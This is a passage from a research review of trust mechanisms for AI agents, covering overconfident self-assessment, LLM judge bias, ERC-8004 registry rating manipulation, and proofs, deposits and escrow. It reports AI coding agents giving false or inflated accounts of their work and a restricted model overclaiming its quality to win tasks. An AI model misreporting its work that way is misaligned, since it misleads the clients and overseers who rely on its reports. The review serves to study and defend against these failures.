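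We can learn little from the score of 0.95 for attested quality, because the simulated router used each agent's true quality and so was bound to do nearly as well as possible. The paper also reports that attested quality beat random choice by an effect size of 9.51 standard deviations, but the averages and spreads in its own table imply about 2.2. The 9.51 figure roughly fits a comparison with choosing by claims.

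The test with real models used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a copy of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. When tasks were assigned by claimed quality, the restricted copy claimed the highest and got all of them. There were only ten tasks, so the gap between average scores of 8.90 and 9.30 is four points in total, which a single bad answer could explain. Choosing by attested quality sent every task to Sonnet and did no better than random choice. Sonnet also graded the answers, including its own.

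Prakash's remedy is to label each quality score with its source: the agent's own claim, the system's record of its past work, a certificate from a trusted issuer, or an external benchmark. The paper provides the labels but no system for issuing or checking certificates, so someone would still have to decide who may issue them, how to test the agents and when a result expires. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* that a digital signature identifies the source of a record, such as a quality score, but can't guarantee its truth. Even an accurate certificate can mislead about an agent's other skills, as Xia and Wang point out about their attack, which used a genuine record on easy tasks.

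### An agent grades its own output

When an agent reports unfinished work as complete, its operator gains if the client accepts the work and pays for it. Often, though, the false report is a mistake that benefits nobody. The client can detect it by testing the result or reading the log of the agent's actions, but people delegate work largely to avoid such checks.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each solution, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

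| Model | Solutions that were correct | Average estimate | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The last column shows how often a randomly chosen correct solution got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A coin toss would score 0.5. The estimates barely distinguished good work from bad. A relying party could easily correct for overconfidence by lowering every estimate by the same amount, but that would not make the estimates any better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

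Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. It also raised the figure in the last column to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, but with 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally.

Newer models also miss their own errors. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent extended a software feature in several stages and never learned whether its earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. In stages after a failure, the agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. The best agent, built on Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of the features.

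A client usually sees only the agent's written report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent said it had fixed a problem with missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its new code had been discarding every database command.

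Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and 69.3% of these had overstated success. *AgentSWE* (2026) found a similar imbalance in reports by agents that build other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. A reputation system could therefore give an agent's admissions of failure more weight than its claims of success. However, if admitting failure lowered an agent's score, its operator would have a reason to make it admit fewer failures.

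An outside checker with access to the log can catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. A relying party without the log can't use this method.

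A log helps less when the uncertainty is in the analysis itself. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read the code and conclusions of data-analysis agents, then predicted how often a reasonable repeat of each analysis would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect, and at only 0.18 when there was none.

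### Agents grade each other

The rated agent gains from false praise, and a rater can gain by praising a partner or marking down a competitor. A rating can also be biased unintentionally, for example when a model prefers answers written the way it would write them. Other raters could notice such a bias only if they don't share it.

To measure this *self-preference*, it isn't enough to count how often a model ranks its own answer first, because its answer may really be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

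self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the self-preference is 2. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured themselves, though by very different amounts:

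| Model | Average rank from all judges | Rivals it ranked below itself | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Opus ranked its own answers above those of almost every rival, but most of the other judges also ranked them best. Sol ranked its own answers highly too, but the other judges mostly found them average. The measure slightly overstates the effect, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven down. If the judges otherwise agreed, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 positions.

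Hiding the authors' names doesn't solve the problem, because self-preference appeared even with the names hidden. Revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 positions. The ranking depended on the judge, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against physicians' judgements, so their results don't show which judge is right.

Barring a model from grading itself isn't enough to prevent bias, because models also favour answers from other models in their family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers they hadn't written. Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in their own family than from other judges. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, which statistically accounted for much of the preference.

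In the same experiment, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Averaging over both orders cancels a simple preference for one position, but a system that makes only one comparison may be recording little more than which answer came first.

Some models do not favour their own answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), two weaker Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Any correction for self-preference therefore has to be based on measurements of the particular model acting as judge.

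### How much ten raters are worth

Averaging many ratings reduces random error, but less so when the raters make the same mistakes. Let *σ*² be the variance of one rating's error, *n* the number of raters and *ρ* the average correlation between the errors of two raters. The variance of the average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*² each, then divides by *n*², which gives:

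variance of the average = (*σ*² / *n*) · (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*)

Suppose ten raters each have a typical error (standard deviation) of one star. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is 0.1 and its typical error is 0.32 stars. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55 and the typical error is 0.74 stars. Two independent raters would do better than these ten. In general, the *effective number* of raters is:

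*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*)

| Correlation | 10 raters are worth | 100 raters are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If ten raters run on the same model with the same instructions and no randomness, they make identical errors and provide no more information than one rater. MiniRep limits three copies to the weight of 1.11 raters, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between their errors.

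A beta score that ignores the correlation between raters understates the uncertainty. Ten good reports, treated as independent, give a score of 0.92 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If the ten raters provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, the score should be 0.74 and the uncertainty 0.52.

The formula also leaves out any bias that affects every rating in the same way. In Ansari and colleagues' data, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher, after controlling for which model wrote them. If all raters reward length, adding more raters won't remove a long-winded agent's advantage.

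### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using raters from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as capability rises, so using more capable raters may reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

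Three studies calculated the value of panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models' answers with the majority opinion of 100 people on questions about how two sentences relate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and *SynthAVE* (2026) examined AI judges that assess labels for online products.

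| Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At a correlation of 0.53, ten judges from one family would be worth about 1.7 independent judges. Human raters also share errors, but apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

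Unanimity among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. "Wrong" means disagreeing with most of the human annotators, who were often divided. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used questions with definite answers and found the same problem. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

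A panel can still be useful. The one in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. The effective number describes the uncertainty of an average, not the accuracy of a vote. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved by themselves. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

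Shared mistakes can also lead a majority filter to exclude the one rater that is right. To allow for shared mistakes, a relying party needs to estimate how correlated the raters' errors are, and Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating this from a small set of examples with trusted answers. This works when raters make the same mistakes without colluding, but colluding raters could answer the test examples independently and coordinate only when they would benefit from a false rating.

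## What has happened in an open registry of AI agents?

Anyone can list an agent in an open registry, and almost anyone can rate it without revealing who or what they are, whereas researchers in the experiments on AI judges chose the raters and knew which models they ran on. ERC-8004, a standard for open registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has been in use since January 2026. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and deal with each other without prior trust.

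### What the registries store

The standard defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a registration file. The file describes the agent and can list *service endpoints*, the addresses where other programs can reach it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each one has a numerical value, up to two labels called tags, and an optional link to a file with further details, such as proof of payment.
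- The validation registry is meant for the results of independent checks, such as running a job a second time.

An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so the buyer gets them too and can then run a different model under the same number.

The reputation registry has no official score. Its summary function returns the plain average of the ratings from the raters the caller selects, and the caller can limit it to one tag. The designers left it to outside services to decide which raters to believe and how to combine their reports.

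### How the rules for raters loosened

In the first draft, raters had to register as agents, and an agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to rate it. A later draft from Ethereum no longer required raters to register, but it still required the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100.

The deployed version has none of these requirements. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that any wallet can rate any agent for a transaction fee, and that the value can be as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. The only restriction is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it. Because this rule checks the wallet's address and not the person behind it, an owner can create a second wallet, fund it with enough for the fee, and rate the agent from there.

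Authorisation wouldn't have prevented this, since the owner could have authorised the second wallet. In the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one commenter asked the designers to drop authorisation because it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks. The commenter was right about ballot stuffing, but authorisation gave some protection against bad-mouthing, because a competitor could rate an agent only after the agent had accepted a task from it. Competitors can now post bad ratings without any contact with the agent.

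### Who registered

Xiong and colleagues collected the records of three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
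| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that declared a service. The paper's abstract calls the endpoints for these services "live", but the figures are based on what the files declare, so fewer may respond to a request.

On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no registration file, as did 37% on Base. On BSC, 79% had a valid file, but most of these files listed no service. Many were copies, and one short description of a trading agent appeared in the files of 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC.

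An empty registration can have an honest explanation. An owner may want to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. An account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. However, few owners came back to add a file. Among the Ethereum agents that started without a file and later got one, 92% got it within a day.

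*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate measurement of Ethereum up to 9 June, found a similar pattern. 95% of agents had no recorded clients, most ratings came from ordinary wallets, and registered agents rarely rated each other. OB-David, who wrote it, took this as a sign that people, not agents, still drive the system. But agents can also use ordinary wallets, so the records can't show whether a person or an agent wrote a rating. Another forum member pointed out that agents may deal with each other without recording anything on Ethereum. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation, especially since Ethereum's fees are high.

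### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a relying party can trust it:

1. *Commensurability*: the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. *Robustness*: a dishonest minority can't move the score as far as it likes.
3. *Groundedness*: each rating reflects a real dealing that others can verify.
4. *Economic soundness*: manipulating the score costs more than it can earn.

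They conclude that the registry, as deployed, meets none of them.

### Mixed scales

The designers deliberately allowed many kinds of rating, including stars, response times, revenue in dollars and a yes or no for whether an agent is reachable. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* explains that revenue might belong in the registry because the intermediaries that process agents' payments often know an agent's revenue better than anyone else and can publish it there.

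Each of these figures can be useful separately, but their average is meaningless. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of them were revenue figures. An agent that responds to a test may get a 1 for "reachable", which counts as almost the lowest possible rating when someone averages it with scores out of 100.

Averaging only ratings with the same tag doesn't fully solve this. On Ethereum, some raters who used the tag "review" gave scores out of 5 and others gave scores out of 100, so a 4 could be praise or a severe complaint. Two perfect scores of 5 and one score of 90 out of 100 would average about 33.

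Some outside services have added their own rules. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, counts only values from 0 to 100 with tags on an approved list. This excludes large revenue figures, but a four-star review recorded as 4 is still within the range. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) defines a format for ratings, and the company's scoring program limits or ignores ratings that don't follow it. Because each service applies different rules, the same agent can score well on one and poorly on another.

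### One rating can set the average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the average to *τ* with a single rating *v*. The new average is:

(*n* · *m* + *v*) / (*n* + 1) = *τ*

Solving for *v* gives the rating the attacker needs:

*v* = (*n* + 1) · *τ* − *n* · *m*

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. To bring its average down to 0, the attacker needs:

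*v* = 1,553 · 0 − 1,552 · 99.9 ≈ −155,045

The registry accepts this value because it is far below the limit of 10³⁸. The average has a breakdown point of zero, and the attacker can exploit this fully because the ratings are almost unbounded.

The earlier draft's limit of 0 to 100 would have blocked this attack, because a single rating of 0 would have lowered the average only to 99.84. But an attacker could bring it below 90 by posting 171 zeros, for about 46 cents at Base's typical fee. If a service used the median instead, the attacker would need more than 1,552 false ratings, at a cost of about $4.20. These figures leave out the cost of setting up extra wallets, which would matter if each wallet could post only one rating. Limits and medians therefore help, but manipulation remains cheap at these fees.

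A rating of −155,045 would also be easy to notice, and it would affect only relying parties that include the attacker's wallet in their average. The records contain little sign of such attacks. Base had only 20 negative ratings, and nearly all of its very large ratings were revenue figures.

### Ratings without dealings

On 30 January 2026, the day after the registries went live on Ethereum, an agent received a score of 80. In the comment, shown on Quicknode's page *Feedback #1* (2026), the rater predicts that the way "they've standardized agent interactions" will change the industry. The comment doesn't mention a task, and the record has no tags or proof of payment.

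Xiong and colleagues found neither proof of payment nor a reference to a specific task in 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 100% on BSC and 99.3% on Base. Many ratings have no readable file that could contain such evidence. Among ratings with a readable file, 95.4% on Ethereum, 100% on BSC and 98.7% on Base still had neither.

A rater might have dealt with the agent without attaching any proof, so the researchers also checked whether the raters on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, the protocol for automatic payments. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Even these raters may have paid a different agent from the one they rated.

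The other 94.9% of ratings weren't necessarily false. Some agents may offer free services, and some raters may have paid from another wallet or in another way. But a relying party can't tell such ratings from invented ones.

### The cost of manipulation

The median fee for posting a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum. One rating was enough to move the median agent's score past 90, so these fees are also the median costs of manipulating a score. Most rated agents have few ratings, on average 4.3 on Base and 2.0 on Ethereum, so their scores are easy to move.

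Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents whose payments they could identify, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74.

That ratio doesn't measure an attacker's profit. Inflating an agent's score earns money only if it brings in clients who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the researchers did not measure how many clients use these scores. They also leave open whether manipulation has caused any financial losses. The ratio is large mainly because ratings are so cheap. An agent that has earned 70 cents in total gives a fraudster little to steal, but the fee for a rating would stay the same if agents began to handle much larger payments.

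### Many raters with one funder

A new wallet can't post a rating until it holds some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee. Someone has to send it that money, and the blockchain records who did. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for Sybil attacks:

1. For each rater, they found the wallet that first sent it money.
2. If the funder was also a rater, they looked for its own first funder, and continued back to the original source.
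3. They grouped raters whose money came from the same source, even if the raters were on different blockchains.
4. They flagged the raters in these groups as Sybils, then recalculated each agent's score without their ratings.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

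Removing the flagged ratings leaves 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents with no ratings. The paper also contains a second set of results, apparently from a different version of the analysis, in which 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% of rated agents have none left. Both sets support the same conclusion.

The two versions differ more on how much the flagged ratings had changed scores. Among agents on Ethereum with ratings from both flagged and unflagged raters, the flagged ratings had raised scores by a median of 11.0 points in one version and 7.0 in the other. The median increase was largest, at 15.9 points, for agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones clients are most likely to choose.

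On BSC, flagged ratings had lowered scores by a median of 9.1 or 10.3 points. On Base, the reduction was either 0.2 or 9.0 points, too wide a difference to tell whether it mattered. Lower scores are not what we would expect if owners were praising their own agents. Some of the flagged wallets could belong to automated monitoring services that test many agents and post similar results for each. A service with 20 wallets should still count as one rater, but that wouldn't mean all its ratings were false.

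### How reliable is the funding test?

Two raters with the same first funder may be strangers who bought currency at the same cryptocurrency exchange, because exchanges often pay many customers' withdrawals from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they describe no step for excluding the ordinary wallets that exchanges commonly pay from. Some of the flagged raters may therefore be unrelated customers of one exchange, and the published percentages don't show how many.

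This error would probably matter most on Ethereum. The paper's counts imply that flagged raters there wrote about three ratings each, compared with about eleven for the others. Ordinary people who tried the registry once or twice would produce this pattern, but disposable fake accounts would too.

The evidence from BSC is much stronger. One wallet funded 20 raters who together wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They posted 6,295 of these within 24 hours, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. Twenty unrelated customers of an exchange would be very unlikely to behave this way.

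The funding test can also miss fakes. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, so the test did not cover them. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers found this group only by tracing who had operated the contract.

Claimed proof of payment didn't help distinguish flagged raters from the rest. On Base, raters claimed to have such proof for 770 ratings, and 92.6% of these came from flagged raters, the same share as for ratings without evidence. The registry doesn't check the claim, so a rater can enter anything. Still, 669 of these ratings contained a code that led to a real payment, and more than 600 of those must have come from flagged raters. These raters could have paid their own agents, copied the codes from other people's payments, or been real customers whom the test flagged by mistake. In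 all but one case the money went into an account shared by every agent on one marketplace, so the payment doesn't show which agent the client hired.

### The same agent on two blockchains

Scores can also be compared across blockchains, a test that doesn't depend on who funded the raters. If ratings measured quality, an agent with a good score on one blockchain should tend to have a good score on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, and there was almost no correlation (0.05) between their scores on the two. For 28 agents on Ethereum and Base, the correlation was 0.14.

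These figures are weaker evidence than they look because nearly all the agents in the first group scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which left little variation to compare. Raters on different blockchains also used different tags, and 28 agents are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, a client who sees a score of 95 on BSC learns almost nothing about the agent's score on Base, which could be anywhere from 40 to 100.

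*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes to give each agent one identity and one combined score across all the blockchains it uses. This would help an honest agent bring its record to a new blockchain, but it would also let an attacker buy ratings where they are cheapest and use them everywhere. Xiong and colleagues therefore argue that each blockchain's ratings should be reliable before they are combined.

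### The designers' answer

The registry's designers warn in Ethereum's draft that an average without a filter on raters is open to Sybil attacks and spam. The deployed summary function requires callers to name the raters they want to include. The designers say their contribution is to make ratings public in a common format, and they expect other services to judge the raters.

Public records make manipulation easier to investigate than it was on Amazon, where He and colleagues had to find fake reviews through the groups that traded them. Xiong and colleagues could trace the funding of thousands of raters without anyone's permission.

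But the designers' answer leaves the hardest part to the relying party, who has to know which raters to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to provide this knowledge were not yet generally available. A few companies calculate scores, but these help only the companies' own users. Filtering also can't supply missing evidence. If a service removed all the flagged raters on BSC, it would have 31 raters left for more than 90,000 agents.

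Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper in response to its comments. The version of 20 October 2026 recommends several changes to the standard:

- a common test of whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide empty registrations;
- a fixed unit and range for each tag;
- a median or trimmed average in place of the plain one, with a limit on each rater's influence;
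- a verifiable payment or task behind each rating, or at least separate counts of ratings with and without such evidence;
- a cost for posting ratings that rises with their influence;
- a limit on the combined influence of raters with the same funder, and a ban on ratings from any wallet in the owner's funding group.

The researchers have not built or tested these changes. Fixed units would solve the problem of mixed scales fairly directly, but the limit on raters with the same funder would be easier to evade. An attacker who knew about it could fund each fake wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange. The system would then have to let the fakes through or treat the exchange's honest customers as one rater.

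## What can support or replace ratings when agents may be adversarial?

Even accurate ratings describe only past jobs. A relying party that fears an attack can also look for evidence about the current job, ask for money it can claim if the job goes wrong, or limit what the agent can do.

### Six bases of trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six reasons one agent might rely on another. In the paper, a "brief" is a signed credential, usually from a third party, and a "claim" is an agent's self-assessment.

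| Basis | What it shows | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | An issuer vouched for the agent's identity or skills | Issuing, renewing and revoking credentials | The issuer is careless or corrupt, or the agent has changed since |
| Claim | What the agent or its operator asserts | Almost nothing | The claim is false |
| Proof | A particular computation or action took place | Extra computing or special hardware | The agent correctly carries out a bad instruction |
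| Stake | The agent has money to lose | Tied-up money, and someone to judge misconduct | Cheating pays more than the deposit, or nobody detects it |
| Reputation | What raters report about past behaviour | Time to build a record | False ratings, new identities or a change in behaviour |
| Constraint | What the agent is unable to do | Lost functions and engineering work | The agent gets around the limits or does harm within them |

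They conclude that none of the six is enough by itself, and recommend more protection as the possible harm grows:

- T0, for reading public data or drafting text: claims and any available briefs, with read-only access.
- T1, for small payments and changes that someone can reverse: signed requests, narrow permissions, a small refundable deposit and a minimum reputation.
- T2, for serious consequences: proofs or agreement among several validators, a deposit or insurance that matches the worst possible loss, and permissions that expire.
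- T3, for critical or life-critical work: all of these, plus human approval, backup agents and an organisation that accepts liability.

At T2, a good score can help choose among eligible agents but can't replace a proof. Hu and Rong based these recommendations on a comparison of designs and ran no experiment, so we don't know how much loss each tier would prevent.

### Checking the work itself

The most direct evidence is a test of the result. If an agent repairs a program, the client can run the program's tests before paying. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to check, so a repair can pass them and still open a security hole. Chishti and colleagues suggest generating new tests for each evaluation so that agents can't prepare for a fixed set.

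Re-execution means having another party run the same job and comparing the results. It can catch an operator that invented its output or used a cheaper model, but it roughly doubles the computation. LLM output is usually partly random, so two honest runs can differ, and the validator must decide how much difference to accept. Two runs of the same faulty model can also make the same mistake, which the comparison would miss.

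A cryptographic proof avoids the second run. The operator commits to a model by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, then proves that this model produced a particular output from a particular input. A *zero-knowledge proof* does this without revealing the model or any private input.

*Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes a design that releases a payment only after such a proof passes. On a test network, one job with a small model used about 970,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum and similar blockchains charge for computation. Checking eight proofs together and reusing payment channels cut this by about 84%. If a million gas costs three cents, a job costs 2.9 cents without these savings and about half a cent with them. Even half a cent is a lot to add to a one-cent payment, and these figures leave out the cost of producing the proof.

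Hardware attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor. It runs a program out of the operator's reach and signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. Anyone relying on that statement has to trust the manufacturer, and an attacker may exploit flaws in the chip or its supply chain.

Proofs and attestation can reveal that an operator has replaced an agent's model while keeping the agent's name, but they don't show that the model gave good advice. Suppose a client asks which of two insurance policies covers flood damage. A valid proof shows that the agreed model processed both documents and answered "policy B". The proof would be just as valid if the model had misread an exclusion or the documents were out of date. Hu and Rong's comparison rates proofs as a strong defence against hallucination (confident false output), but this holds only if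 the proof covers the correctness of the answer as well as the computation. Storing the proof on a blockchain doesn't help. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blockchain cannot determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or its information true.

An agent's owner may also choose who checks its work. In Ethereum's draft ERC-8004 standard, the owner or operator requests each validation and names the validator, who responds with a number from 0 to 100. The relying party must then decide which validators to believe, just as it must with raters.

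*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a standard for verifying registered agents that checks their wallets, contracts, program code, websites and images, but not the work they do. The overall risk score is the mean of the separate scores, each from 0 to 100. If four checks return 5 and the wallet check returns 80, the top of the "high risk" range, the mean is 20 and the agent counts as low risk.

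### Deposits

A deposit gives the agent something to lose on the current job. Suppose cheating brings an extra gain of *G*, whether or not anyone notices, and the agent then forfeits a deposit of *D* with probability *p*. Leaving reputation aside, cheating doesn't pay when:

*D* > *G* / *p*

If an agent can gain $200 by cheating and has an even chance of being punished, its deposit must exceed $400 to deter it. Each job needs its own deposit, because an agent with one $400 deposit and ten such jobs could gain $2,000 by cheating on all of them.

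A deposit large enough to deter an agent from cheating can be far too small to compensate the client. For example, an agent might save $5 by skipping a security check and cause a $10,000 loss. If it had a 50% chance of losing its deposit, any deposit above $10 would deter it, but $10 would cover almost none of the client's loss.

Deposits also burden honest agents. If an honest agent wrongly forfeits a $400 deposit on 1% of jobs, it loses an average of $4 per job, plus the cost of tying up the money. Hu and Rong warn that large deposits favour wealthy operators and don't deter an attacker who is willing to lose money to do harm.

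The value of *p* depends on who decides whether misconduct occurred. If the rule is precise, as with a missed deadline or a failed proof, a program can decide. Disputes about quality need a judge, such as a person or a panel of agents. Hu and colleagues, a separate team, propose that authorised regulators arbitrate using signed records of what each agent did, and that a program on a restricted blockchain then takes the deposit. ERC-8004 leaves penalties to outside protocols.

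Paying forfeited deposits to whoever reports misconduct encourages people to look for it, but also gives them a reason to invent it. Hu and Rong therefore want penalties to depend on faults that others can reproduce.

### Evaluators paid through escrow

Escrow protects the client by holding back the payment until someone approves the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for this, which is still a draft:

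1. The client creates a job with a deadline and an evaluator, and agrees a price with the provider.
2. The client pays the price into a program on the blockchain.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work.
4. The evaluator approves the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the deadline passes first, the client gets a refund.

The evaluator's decision is final. An evaluator that colludes with the provider can approve worthless work, and one that colludes with the client can reject good work or let the deadline pass. The client may also act as evaluator, and a dishonest client can then reject work it has already received and take back the money.

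Even an independent evaluator may have a reason to approve bad work. In the draft's example code, the evaluator earns a percentage of the price for approving the work and nothing for rejecting it.

In the forum thread *ERC-8183*, one participant proposes that evaluators put up their own deposits and be assigned to jobs by a random draw weighted by deposit. A client then couldn't pick an accomplice in advance. An attacker with 20% of the deposits would still evaluate about 20% of jobs. Requiring a majority of three independently drawn evaluators would reduce the share of jobs the attacker controls to about 10%, but the client would have to pay all three. Mao and colleagues list collusion over escrow among the attacks on agent commerce, though they class it as one of the more speculative.

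Crapis and colleagues recommend sending job outcomes to ERC-8004 as reputation signals. These would be grounded ratings, since the blockchain records the payment, but their draft doesn't prevent one person from using three wallets to act as client, provider and evaluator. That person would get the payment back, minus any fees, and the registry would record a successful job even though no real client was served.

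Paid evaluation also makes little sense for very small jobs. If an evaluator charges at least $1.00, checking a $0.01 payment costs 100 times what the client could lose. Ramji and colleagues raise this objection in their comparison of reputation methods. Such small payments are common in x402, and Base's *Accepting payments* guide tells sellers that there is no minimum. A percentage fee doesn't solve the problem, because 5% of one cent is $0.0005, which pays for very little checking. Card networks have a similar problem with fixed fees, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a $0.30 fee on a $0.31 payment.

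*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) estimates the cost of having people review payments that a fraud detector has flagged. It assumes each review costs $1.00, 143 times the median payment of $0.007 in its data. Protecting $18 of payments costs about $130 in one of its calculations and $138 in another. The table shows how the cost, including fraud the detector misses, changes with payment size.

| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of the payments protected |
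|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

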